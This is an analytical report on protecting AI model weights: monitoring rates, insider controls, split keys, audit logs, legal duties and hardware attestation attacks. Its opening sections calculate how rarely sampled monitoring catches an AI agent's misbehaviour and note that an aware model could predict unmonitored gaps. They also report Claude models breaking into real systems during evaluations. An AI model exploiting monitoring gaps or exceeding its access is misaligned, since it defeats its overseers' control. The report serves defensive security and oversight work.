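| Tool calls with possible impact, from common coding agents | 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Answers with visible reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| All traffic, not consistently | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

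If a monitor samples 0.2 per cent of actions, an agent has to misbehave 347 times before the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of checking at least one of those actions, and 1,497 times before the chance reaches 95 per cent. If the agent misbehaves ten times a day, the monitor will take 50 days on average to check one of those actions. At that pace, the chance of checking one within two weeks, the length of the Mythos Preview exposure, is 24 per cent. Sampling at this rate can detect repeated misbehaviour but will almost always miss a single theft.

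The result also depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or individual calls. ai.rud.is concludes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2 per cent. If the monitor sampled whole runs, it had a 1.2 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six in which Claude models were first found to have broken into real systems. If it sampled individual calls, and each of those runs contained 100 suspicious ones, it had a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one suspicious call.

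A check can miss a bad event. Anthropic passes flagged traffic through another filter, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the filter cut false alarms about 185-fold, but it also discarded most of the real alarms in two of Anthropic's tests. If the whole chain detects a fraction *r* of the bad events it examines, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *rs*)^*m*. With *r* at 40 per cent, the 86 per cent in the table falls to 55 per cent.

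The formula also assumes that nobody can choose to act where there is no monitoring. Anthropic's monitoring skips steps without tool calls, and the company acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the other gaps. There are also simple ways to disable the monitoring, which Anthropic left out of the public version. Its models didn't name these when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. thezvi objects to exempting any traffic and would give every output at least a small random chance of being checked. This would add little expense and leave no output certain to go unchecked, though it would rarely catch anything by itself.

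Requests to read weights, grant access or use an exemption are rare, so a laboratory can check all of them and a sample of other requests. Anthropic has a more ambitious goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". It aims to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems.

Complete records also let a developer search for incidents it missed, provided someone thinks to do so. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressman, noted that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar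 failure. By then an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught these incidents.

### A test plan for a reviewer

An outside reviewer who only reads a company's documents can check its reasoning but not its controls. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In an earlier exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

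A reviewer with that kind of access, and written permission, could run the following tests on a scoped-access system.

| Test | What the reviewer does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expired token | Sends a valid request just before six, then repeats it at ten past | The service refuses the repeat |
| Another machine | Copies a working token to a second laptop | The service refuses it and alerts the security team |
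| Forbidden combination | Merges an adapter, then tries to download the result | One of the two steps fails |
| Exemption | Switches a filter off and sends a message it would normally block | The message gets through and the flag still appears in the log |
| Trial exfiltration | Tries to move a dummy weight file out | The transfer stays under the cap and sets off an alarm |
| Revocation drill | Reports a token stolen at a random hour | Every token derived from it stops working within the target time |

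Each test should also check that the log contains the right entry. For example, a service should both refuse an expired token and record the attempt.

For the trial exfiltration, the laboratory stores a file of random numbers in the enclave, with the same size and format as real weights. The staff on duty shouldn't know about the test. The reviewer then tries to send the file out by several routes, such as a direct transfer, an encrypted one, cloud storage and text disguised as the model's answers. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, no more than 360 megabytes should leave in an hour. If more does, there is a route that the cap doesn't cover. The reviewer should also record how much had left when the alarm went off.

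In the revocation drill, a program uses the stolen token once a second while other programs use narrower tokens obtained from it. The time to revoke ends with the last successful request from any of these programs, which may be long after an administrator cancels the token. To measure the time to detect, which was the problem in the vendor case, the reviewer can then repeat the drill without reporting the theft and wait for somebody to notice.

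Passing a test once is weak evidence that a control works if the control fails only occasionally. By the same sampling formula, a reviewer has to run a check 299 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail if it fails once in 100 attempts. A script can make that many attempts with expired tokens in a few minutes. Trial exfiltrations and drills take too much work to repeat so often, so a single pass in one of them is weaker evidence than a pass in the scripted test.

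The reviewer could choose further tests using RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. The controls are adapted from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST and matched to 31 highly feasible attack methods. RAND thinks a developer could put them in place within six to twelve months. The reviewer would still need to test whether the controls work, because a completed checklist shows only that they exist, as Anthropic's biological filters did throughout the eleven months.

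### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect those models and the machines that hold them. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists security measures but lets signatories use others that achieve the same end. The listed measures include a register of every place that stores the weights, a review at least every six months of who and what may access them, limits on output rates, and independent security reviews.

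This is fairly close to the test plan, though the code sets no time limit for revoking access. It is also in some tension with Anthropic's security claim, which excludes sophisticated insiders. The code doesn't define how capable an insider a developer must be able to stop, so regulators would have to decide whether that exclusion is acceptable.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't prescribe particular controls, so a developer that commits to less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach.

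The rules differ most on reporting. Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. California allows 15 days, but counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. New York allows 72 hours. These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, or establishes that one has happened, so developers never have to report a theft that nobody detects.

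## Limiting administrators and other insiders

Each control described so far has an administrator who can usually switch it off. If a laboratory's policy lets nobody read the model weights, an administrator could still change the policy, issue herself a token to read them, copy the file, restore the policy and delete the log entries. A cap on outbound data would slow her down, unless she also administered the cap. An attacker who stole her login could do the same, so limiting administrators' powers also protects a laboratory whose staff are all honest.

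### What each person could do alone

| Person | What they could do alone | Who else should have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Identity administrator | Register a new hardware key in a researcher's name and sign in as her | A second administrator, with a notice to the researcher |
| Policy writer | Add a rule that lets her own account read weights | Someone from the team that owns the model |
| Holder of the token service's signing key | Forge a token for any person, model and period | Other people who each hold part of the key |
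| Log administrator | Delete the entries that show a theft | An outside party with its own copy |
| Release engineer | Ship a version of the token service that skips a check | Another engineer, who reads and signs the change |
| Executive | Order any of these people to act, or dismiss one who refuses | Someone who does not report to the executive |
| Cloud host's staff | Open a machine that holds the weights, or attach equipment to it | Guards from a separate team, and hardware that the host cannot read |

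In a young company, one person may hold several of these roles. The worst combination is the power to grant access and the power to edit the log, because someone with both can steal and hide the theft. A laboratory should therefore run the composition test on its administrators as well as its researchers.

Executives are hard to limit because they can act through their staff without having an account on any system. Software that requires two approvals, whatever the requester's rank, gives a junior administrator a reason to refuse an executive's request, so she doesn't have to rely on courage alone. She also needs someone outside the chain of command to report the request to, such as a board committee.

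### Separate duties and temporary powers

Separating duties requires the fewest resources. The people who write access rules cannot issue tokens, the people who run the token service cannot edit its logs, and nobody can approve their own request. A laboratory with three administrators can manage most of this, though it is harder when one of them is on holiday.

With time-limited elevation, an administrator's everyday account has no special privileges. When she has to repair the token service, she requests the privileges for that one job, and they expire after an hour or two. If she needs elevated privileges for two hours a week, someone who takes over her account at a random moment has about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding them active. An intruder who can wait for her next repair will still get them.

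Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action. It works only if both approve the same thing, so a careful system ties their approval to the exact text of the change:

1. An administrator writes the change, for example "project 12 may fine-tune version 3 of this base model until Friday". Software calculates a fingerprint of the text.
2. The system picks an approver from another team and shows her the full text on her own device.
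3. Both people sign the fingerprint with their hardware keys.
4. The token service checks that two different people signed the same fingerprint, then makes that change and no other.

The token service enforces the rule in step 4, so an administrator who can alter the service can remove the rule. Someone who can edit the list of approvers can add a friend's account and supply both signatures. Changes to the service's software and to the list must therefore go through the same procedure as any other dangerous change.

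Requiring two people to approve an action slows it down, which matters in an emergency. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on warns organisations to consider this before they require two approvals where an immediate response protects public safety. A sensible compromise is to let any one administrator withdraw access but require two to grant it. A malicious administrator could then lock everyone out temporarily, but the laboratory could recover.

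### Keys that nobody holds alone

Splitting a key among several people relies on arithmetic, rather than on approval software that checks for two signatures, so an administrator cannot switch it off. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The laboratory draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say *y = 7 + 4x*, and gives each custodian one point on it: 11 at position 1, 15 at position 2 and 19 at position 3. Custodians 1 and 3 can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4 and it crosses the axis at 11 − 4 = 7. A custodian with only one point can draw a line through it to any height on the axis, so she learns nothing about the secret. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes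 this exactly true. To require *k* custodians instead of two, the laboratory uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

The laboratory has to choose *k*. The table assumes five custodians, each with a 1 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control and an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when needed.

| Custodians needed | Chance that an attacker controls enough of them | Chance that the laboratory cannot reach enough of them |
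|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | Less than 0.001% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring two or three of five is a reasonable choice. Requiring all five would hardly improve security and would lock the laboratory out of its own key 40% of the time.

When custodians combine their shares, the whole key briefly exists on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. Threshold signing avoids this because each custodian uses her share to calculate part of a signature, and software joins the parts into a valid signature without assembling the key. This suits the token service's signing key, but the service signs thousands of tokens a day, too many for people to approve individually. The laboratory can instead give the shares to separate machines under separate administrators and keep human custodians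 for rare jobs, such as replacing the key.

A split key protects encrypted weights in storage, but not after a program has decrypted them to answer a question.

### Twenty administrators, one per cent each

Suppose 20 administrators each have a 1 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year, through a stolen login, a bribe or a threat. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5 per cent, which leaves a 1.7 per cent chance that an attacker controls at least two. Under these assumptions, requiring two administrators for any dangerous change, instead of one, makes it about eleven times less likely that an attacker controls enough administrators to make such a change.

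The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the independence assumption is the weaker of the two. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Who must agree | Extra assumption | Chance that an attacker can act |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 20 | None | 18.2% |
| Any 2 of 20 | None | 1.7% |
| Any 3 of 20 | None | 0.1% |
| 1 from each of two teams of ten | None | 0.9% |
| Any 2 of 20 | A 1% chance that one failure exposes everybody | 2.7% |
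| Any 3 of 20 | A 1% chance that one failure exposes everybody | 1.1% |
| Any 2 of 20 | The approver agrees without reading half the time | 9.9% |

Shared device management can cause such a common failure. If the same management software can install programs on all 20 laptops, whoever controls that software controls all 20 administrators' approvals. Requiring a third person then lowers the risk only from 2.7 to 1.1 per cent, and no larger quorum can lower it below 1 per cent. The laboratory would do better to give some approvers devices that a different team manages.

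A manager who can order both administrators to sign can defeat a two-signature rule alone. Taking the signatures from different teams therefore helps much more if the teams report to different people.

Routine approval is probably the most common failure, and the hardest to see in a log, because every entry looks correct. If approvers accept nine requests in ten without reading them, the risk rises to 16.6 per cent and the second signature adds almost no protection. Letting requesters choose their approver is also dangerous. If a requester can ask 19 colleagues in turn, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving without reading the request, the chance that at least one approves is 86 per cent. The system should pick the approver, and a refusal should alert the security team.

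Badge records can also be wrong because one employee does another a favour. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* describes the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, who had access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at his building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. The badge system recorded a valid badge at the right door, and only surveillance footage showed who was holding it. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

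An attacker who knows that he needs two administrators will use what he learns from the first to reach another, so the compromises are not independent. If controlling one administrator gave him a 5 per cent chance with each of the others, his overall chance of controlling two would be about 11 per cent. Having fewer administrators reduces the risk whether or not the compromises are independent. If they are, cutting the number from 20 to ten lowers the chance of two being compromised from 1.7 to 0.4 per cent.

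### Records the laboratory cannot rewrite

Dual authorisation makes theft harder, but the laboratory still needs a log that its own log administrator cannot edit undetected. A chain of fingerprints makes edits visible. Each entry *e* gets a fingerprint *h* calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so that *h₅₀₀ = F(h₄₉₉, e₅₀₀)*. An administrator who alters entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. She could recalculate them all in seconds, so the laboratory sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, once a minute. When the auditor next checks the chain, the altered version will not match the fingerprint the auditor received earlier.

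A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the entries, so the laboratory can send it to an outsider without disclosing its research. But a fingerprint can't restore a deleted log. To make that possible, somebody else has to keep a full copy on a system that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Another department can do this if nobody below the chief executive can give orders to both departments.

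These measures do not catch events missing from the log. An administrator who controls the token service can make it issue a token without recording it. The laboratory can look for such gaps by comparing logs from systems with different administrators, since the token service should have a matching entry for each file that a storage system served. The release engineer could also alter the token service to report false information, so a laboratory may want hardware proof of which software is running.

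### Vetting the people who remain

No matter how a laboratory divides its powers, a few people will still hold many of them. Thiergart and colleagues propose that an SL5 laboratory assign each job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5).

| Level | What the employee agrees to | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
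| SenL-3 | Also to report foreign contacts and limit second jobs | More monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also to follow dual authorisation and give notice of travel | Interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 | Also to follow custodians' rules and accept limits after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the weights |

The laboratory rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Any two-person operation on the weights must include at least one SenL-5 custodian. Only custodians may enter the secure rooms unescorted. Even a SenL-4 employee must stay with a custodian, and the laboratory logs what the employee does there.

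Employees at every level fill in a form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government gives applicants for security clearances. The government can compare the answers with its own intelligence, but a company can check them only against sources that private employers may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited", and their first open question is whether it is sufficient. They suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts, information from government or new legislation. They also cite the weakness of vetting as a reason for dual authorisation.

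Another gap in the draft is who certifies secure rooms. For government secure rooms, an official outside the project certifies that the room meets the standard. In the SL5 version, the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager does so, which is convenient but leaves the judgement to someone the executives can overrule.

Monitoring staff also has drawbacks. The government guidance that the draft reproduces cites compelling evidence that open discontent or conflict with colleagues often precedes insider crime, and therefore recommends using personnel records. It also warns that doing so could raise significant privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. If a laboratory treats complaints as a sign of danger, its staff may stop reporting the problems it most needs to hear about.

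*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders in AI, government and security. Its agenda includes vetting people for sensitive access, but the leaders did not score this among the ten most important priorities. Protecting models inside special hardware came fourth and a tamper-resistant module for weights came eighth. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to laboratories. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring Irregular business, but does not name the two hardware priorities among them.

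### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

A laboratory can vet its own employees, but its models often run on machines owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A dispute over one of Anthropic's promises depended on whether those companies' staff counted as insiders.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote excluded sophisticated insiders, defined, as in Anthropic's later risk reports, by their access to systems that process model weights.

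*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by an outside critic, argues that weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, so it had to withstand such teams at its own hosts, which the critic thought unlikely. The critic sent Anthropic the argument a month or two before publishing it, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, left a note on the post.

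In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He had asked colleagues but was still not sure why the policy instead referred to access to systems that process the weights, which leads to quite different results.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | Data-centre managers at a cloud host | What follows |
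|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights (the wording) | Outside the promise | The exclusion covers people at other companies, some of them competitors |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (the employee's reading) | Inside the promise | Anthropic has to be able to stop them |

The employee read the question as whether the cloud companies' controls are good enough. His impression was that they were, though he stressed that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked them. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro hardware, which gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data and which the security firm NCC Group had reviewed without finding a gap. The critic answered that there is a long history of attacks by people with unlimited access to the hardware, and guessed that a mildly sophisticated team could extract the weights from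 a typical rack. Nobody in the exchange cited a test of that guess on Anthropic's machines.

The critic has the better argument about the wording, because under that definition Anthropic's promise covered fewer people each time the company gave more people access. The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic kept the promise. The employee also pointed out that leaving an attacker out of the standard did not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft.

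The definition mattered because version 2.2 required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show it met the standard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the required protections were not ready in time. Anthropic has since separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

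In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections of the old standard. The measures it lists for the whole industry are much stricter about insiders. Once AI can do the work of a laboratory's entire research staff, or dramatically speeds up AI progress, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do much to increase the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Its own plan for that stage includes "eyes on everything", a central log of development work that would cover people as well as models. The people who administer that log will need the same limits as any other administrator.

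### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or attempting to use a device to intercept private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the evidence. According to the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room he had no permission to enter, where executives met officials and business partners. OpenAI's staff found the recorder plugged into a USB port on 30 September, about two days after investigators think it was installed.

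Prosecutors also allege that he used an internal productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. If so, he needed only ordinary employee access, since the tool presumably answered such questions for anybody. He would not have needed an administrator to misuse their powers or a token for the weights. People also discuss training methods and product plans aloud, and a permission system for models cannot stop someone from recording those conversations.

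The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested man had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI made this statement about its own systems within days of the arrest, but it is consistent with the charge, which concerns only recorded speech.

Prosecutors first opposed bail, citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that by late November prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the next hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings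 at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, and his lawyer said that most or all of the government's concerns would prove unfounded. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Three people said that staff often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing models,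 and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source confirmed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

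An outside firm showed in July how much an ordinary OpenAI employee's account could reach. Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees, and from there got into internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said that it had taken steps against similar attacks. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Splitting a repository by project, so that engineers see only the code they work on, would slow some of them down, but it would also have given the Hacktron researchers access to much less code.

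## Checking what the operator runs with hardware attestation

Dual approval and split keys make it harder for one administrator to tamper with the software that enforces access. But outsiders must still trust the laboratory about which software is running, and a laboratory that rents servers must trust the cloud company. With attestation, the hardware signs a record of the software it is running, so a person can check that software without relying on the people who run the machine.

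Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, which runs a program in hardware-protected memory that the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. The protected area, called a trusted execution environment, is part of a single computer, whereas a weight enclave is a set of machines. The current versions from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) protect a complete virtual machine, so customers can move existing programs into one unmodified, as *πCreds* (2026) explains.

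### From start-up to the key

Suppose the laboratory rents servers from a cloud company to run the drug-interaction researcher's fine-tuning service. The laboratory stores the encrypted weights on those servers and keeps the decryption key in a small key service on its own premises.

1. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. Before the program runs, the processor calculates a fingerprint of everything loaded into the protected memory. This fingerprint is called the measurement, and changing one line of the program changes it.
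2. The key service sends the program a random number. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret, and asks the processor for a report.
3. The processor puts the measurement, its own firmware version, the random number and the program's public key into the report. It signs the report with a key that comes from a secret set in the chip at manufacture.
4. The key service checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the chip maker. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent, and that the measurement is on its list of approved programs.
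5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it. The cloud company carries this message but can't open it.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. A customer who wants to send private documents to a model can follow the same steps, releasing the documents instead of a key.

Firmware is the chip maker's software inside the processor, and old versions often have known flaws. The host could reinstall an old version, exploit it and claim to be running the new one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes AMD's defence, which gives each version a different signing key. In simplified form, the chip applies a one-way function *H* to a secret seed 255 − *v* times to get the key material for version *v*. That means 227 applications for version 28 and 226 for version 29. Someone who breaks into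 version 28 would have to run *H* backwards to sign as version 29, which is infeasible. The defence fails if anyone obtains the seed.

### Giving a permission to a program

The researcher's session credential shows that she may train a certain model this afternoon, but not which program will do the training. If the key service requires both her credential and an attestation, it limits the permission to one person using one program. A thief who steals her credential and starts his own program gets no key, because his program isn't on the approved list. An administrator who adds a line to the training program to copy the weights changes its measurement and gets no key either.

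Attestation can also put a time limit on a copy of the weights, which a credential can't do alone. The laboratory can write the program to request permission from the key service every hour and erase the weights if it gets no answer. As long as the hardware protection holds, the cloud company can't remove those instructions without losing access to the key, because the measurement covers them.

A measurement describes a program when it starts. If an approved program has a flaw, an intruder can take it over later and read the weights while the machine's reports continue to match the approved program. A cap on outbound data would still limit how much the intruder could send out. Attestation protects the laboratory against someone who replaces its software, but the laboratory has to find the flaws in that software.

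### What the laboratory still has to trust

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of an attestation depends on the hardware design, how current the list of approved software is, and the vendor's signing infrastructure. The table lists what remains in the trusted computing base in the example.

| What the laboratory trusts | What happens if the trust is misplaced |
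|---|---|
| The chip maker | A deliberate or accidental flaw in the chip opens the protected memory |
| The signing keys, in the chip and at the maker | Whoever has them can sign a false report |
| The approved program | The hardware protects a program that leaks the weights |
| Whoever approves updates | A harmful program gets onto the approved list |
| The building | Someone with access to the machine attaches equipment to it |

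A chip maker could also abuse its position on behalf of a government. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake protected machine. They might not be able to read the memory of a real machine that was already running, but a fake one would still endanger the laboratory's weights, because the key service would send it the key to them.

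Every new version of the program has a new measurement, which the laboratory must add to its list of approved measurements. The laboratory must also remove old versions with known flaws, because the cloud company could otherwise start one of them. Anyone who can edit the list alone can release the weights to any program, so changes to the list need a quorum of approvers.

### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

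Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections in the past two years. In the table, "host control" means control of the server software that manages the virtual machines. A cloud company's administrators have this control, and confidential computing is specifically meant to withstand it.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | A $50 device and physical access | Out of scope |
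| WireTap (2025) | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | A cheap device and physical access | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000, physical access and host control | Out of scope |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD servers | Host control | Low severity, patches out since July 2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Three generations of AMD servers | Host control | Patches from November 2025 |
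| TDXRay (2026) | Intel servers | Host control | Software in the protected machine can prevent it |
| BadFuse (2026) | First AMD chips with SEV-SNP | Host control and the ability to replace firmware | Security brief in May on an earlier flaw it relies on |
| Staleus (2026) | AMD servers | Host control | Security bulletin in June |

The physical attacks are now cheap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The Battering RAM device cost $50, according to The Hacker News. Both devices fall within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, so equipment cost is no longer a barrier, and a laboratory has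 to rely on the difficulty of reaching a machine and knowing how to attack it.

An attacker also need not compromise the machine that holds the weights. Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, and could then sign reports for programs running with no protection. If the laboratory's key service accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to request the weights. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Phala Network's dstack, a toolkit for running programs in protected machines. They passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a report from a different computer while the work ran on unprotected hardware, and a customer who checked that report would have found nothing wrong with it.

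Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from their products' security guarantees. For that reason, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position. However, AMD did release patches for another attack that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while repeating that the attack fell outside its threat model.

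TEE.fail probably can't be patched, because Intel has indicated that microcode updates can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. The older protection for personal computers was stronger but covered only 512 megabytes. Server chips gave up part of that protection to cover a terabyte, which is roughly how much memory a large model needs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel discontinued the stronger version partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

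The vendors have a fair point, because building security is a sensible way to stop physical tampering. But Chuang and colleagues note that many customers use these chips to avoid trusting the operator, and the operator owns the building. For a laboratory on rented servers, confidential computing narrows the group it must trust from everyone who administers the cloud to those with physical access to the machines. That is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether Anthropic's hosts can withstand attacks by their own data-centre managers.

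The practical answer is for a laboratory to list the individual chips it knows to be in guarded buildings and refuse all others, even genuine ones. Chuang and colleagues call this whitelisting. Intel recommends something similar, noting that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article, reports Meta's claim that the set-up behind WhatsApp's AI features would stop someone with a stolen key from impersonating its servers. All these measures force an attacker to reach one of the listed machines, which is much harder than buying a machine of their own.

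The software attacks need no access to the building, but vendors can usually patch them. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported one of them, Fabricked, to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists patches from November and gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10, counting only harm to the integrity of the protected machine. Tom's Hardware described more serious consequences, saying a malicious host could read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

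Once a patch is available, the key service should refuse machines without it. For Fabricked, AMD tells customers with its 7003-series chips to require firmware version 29 or later. However, Shen and Qin extracted the secret seed from chips in that series using only software, and the seed let them sign as any firmware version. An attacker who does the same can forge evidence of having installed the Fabricked patch, so a laboratory with valuable weights can refuse the whole generation.

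*Staleus* (2026) gave a malicious host full read and write access inside an AMD virtual machine that had passed attestation. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that programs can prevent that attack by following its guidance on side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that a running program gives away. That may be true, but it leaves prevention to whoever writes the approved program.

### Accelerators that depend on the processor

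Models run mostly on AI accelerators, separate chips that do the heavy arithmetic, so these need protection too. Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, each accelerator should have its own identity key, set at manufacture, and block the host from reading its memory, whatever the host's software does. It should also encrypt its traffic with other accelerators. Since the weights must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, the draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores. This protection might erase the data if someone opens the chip.

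Current products fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment in the main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so an attack on that processor also endangers the weights on the accelerator. This is how TEE.fail could defeat NVIDIA's attestation without attacking an NVIDIA chip. The commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, while the SL5 draft is meant to defend against states that would pay to get someone into the building.

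Attestation shows which operations the accelerator may run, but not the order in which a hostile host will request them, so the host could still combine authorised operations to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies for weight enclaves, approved sequences and fused operations, which differ in how soon a laboratory could use them.

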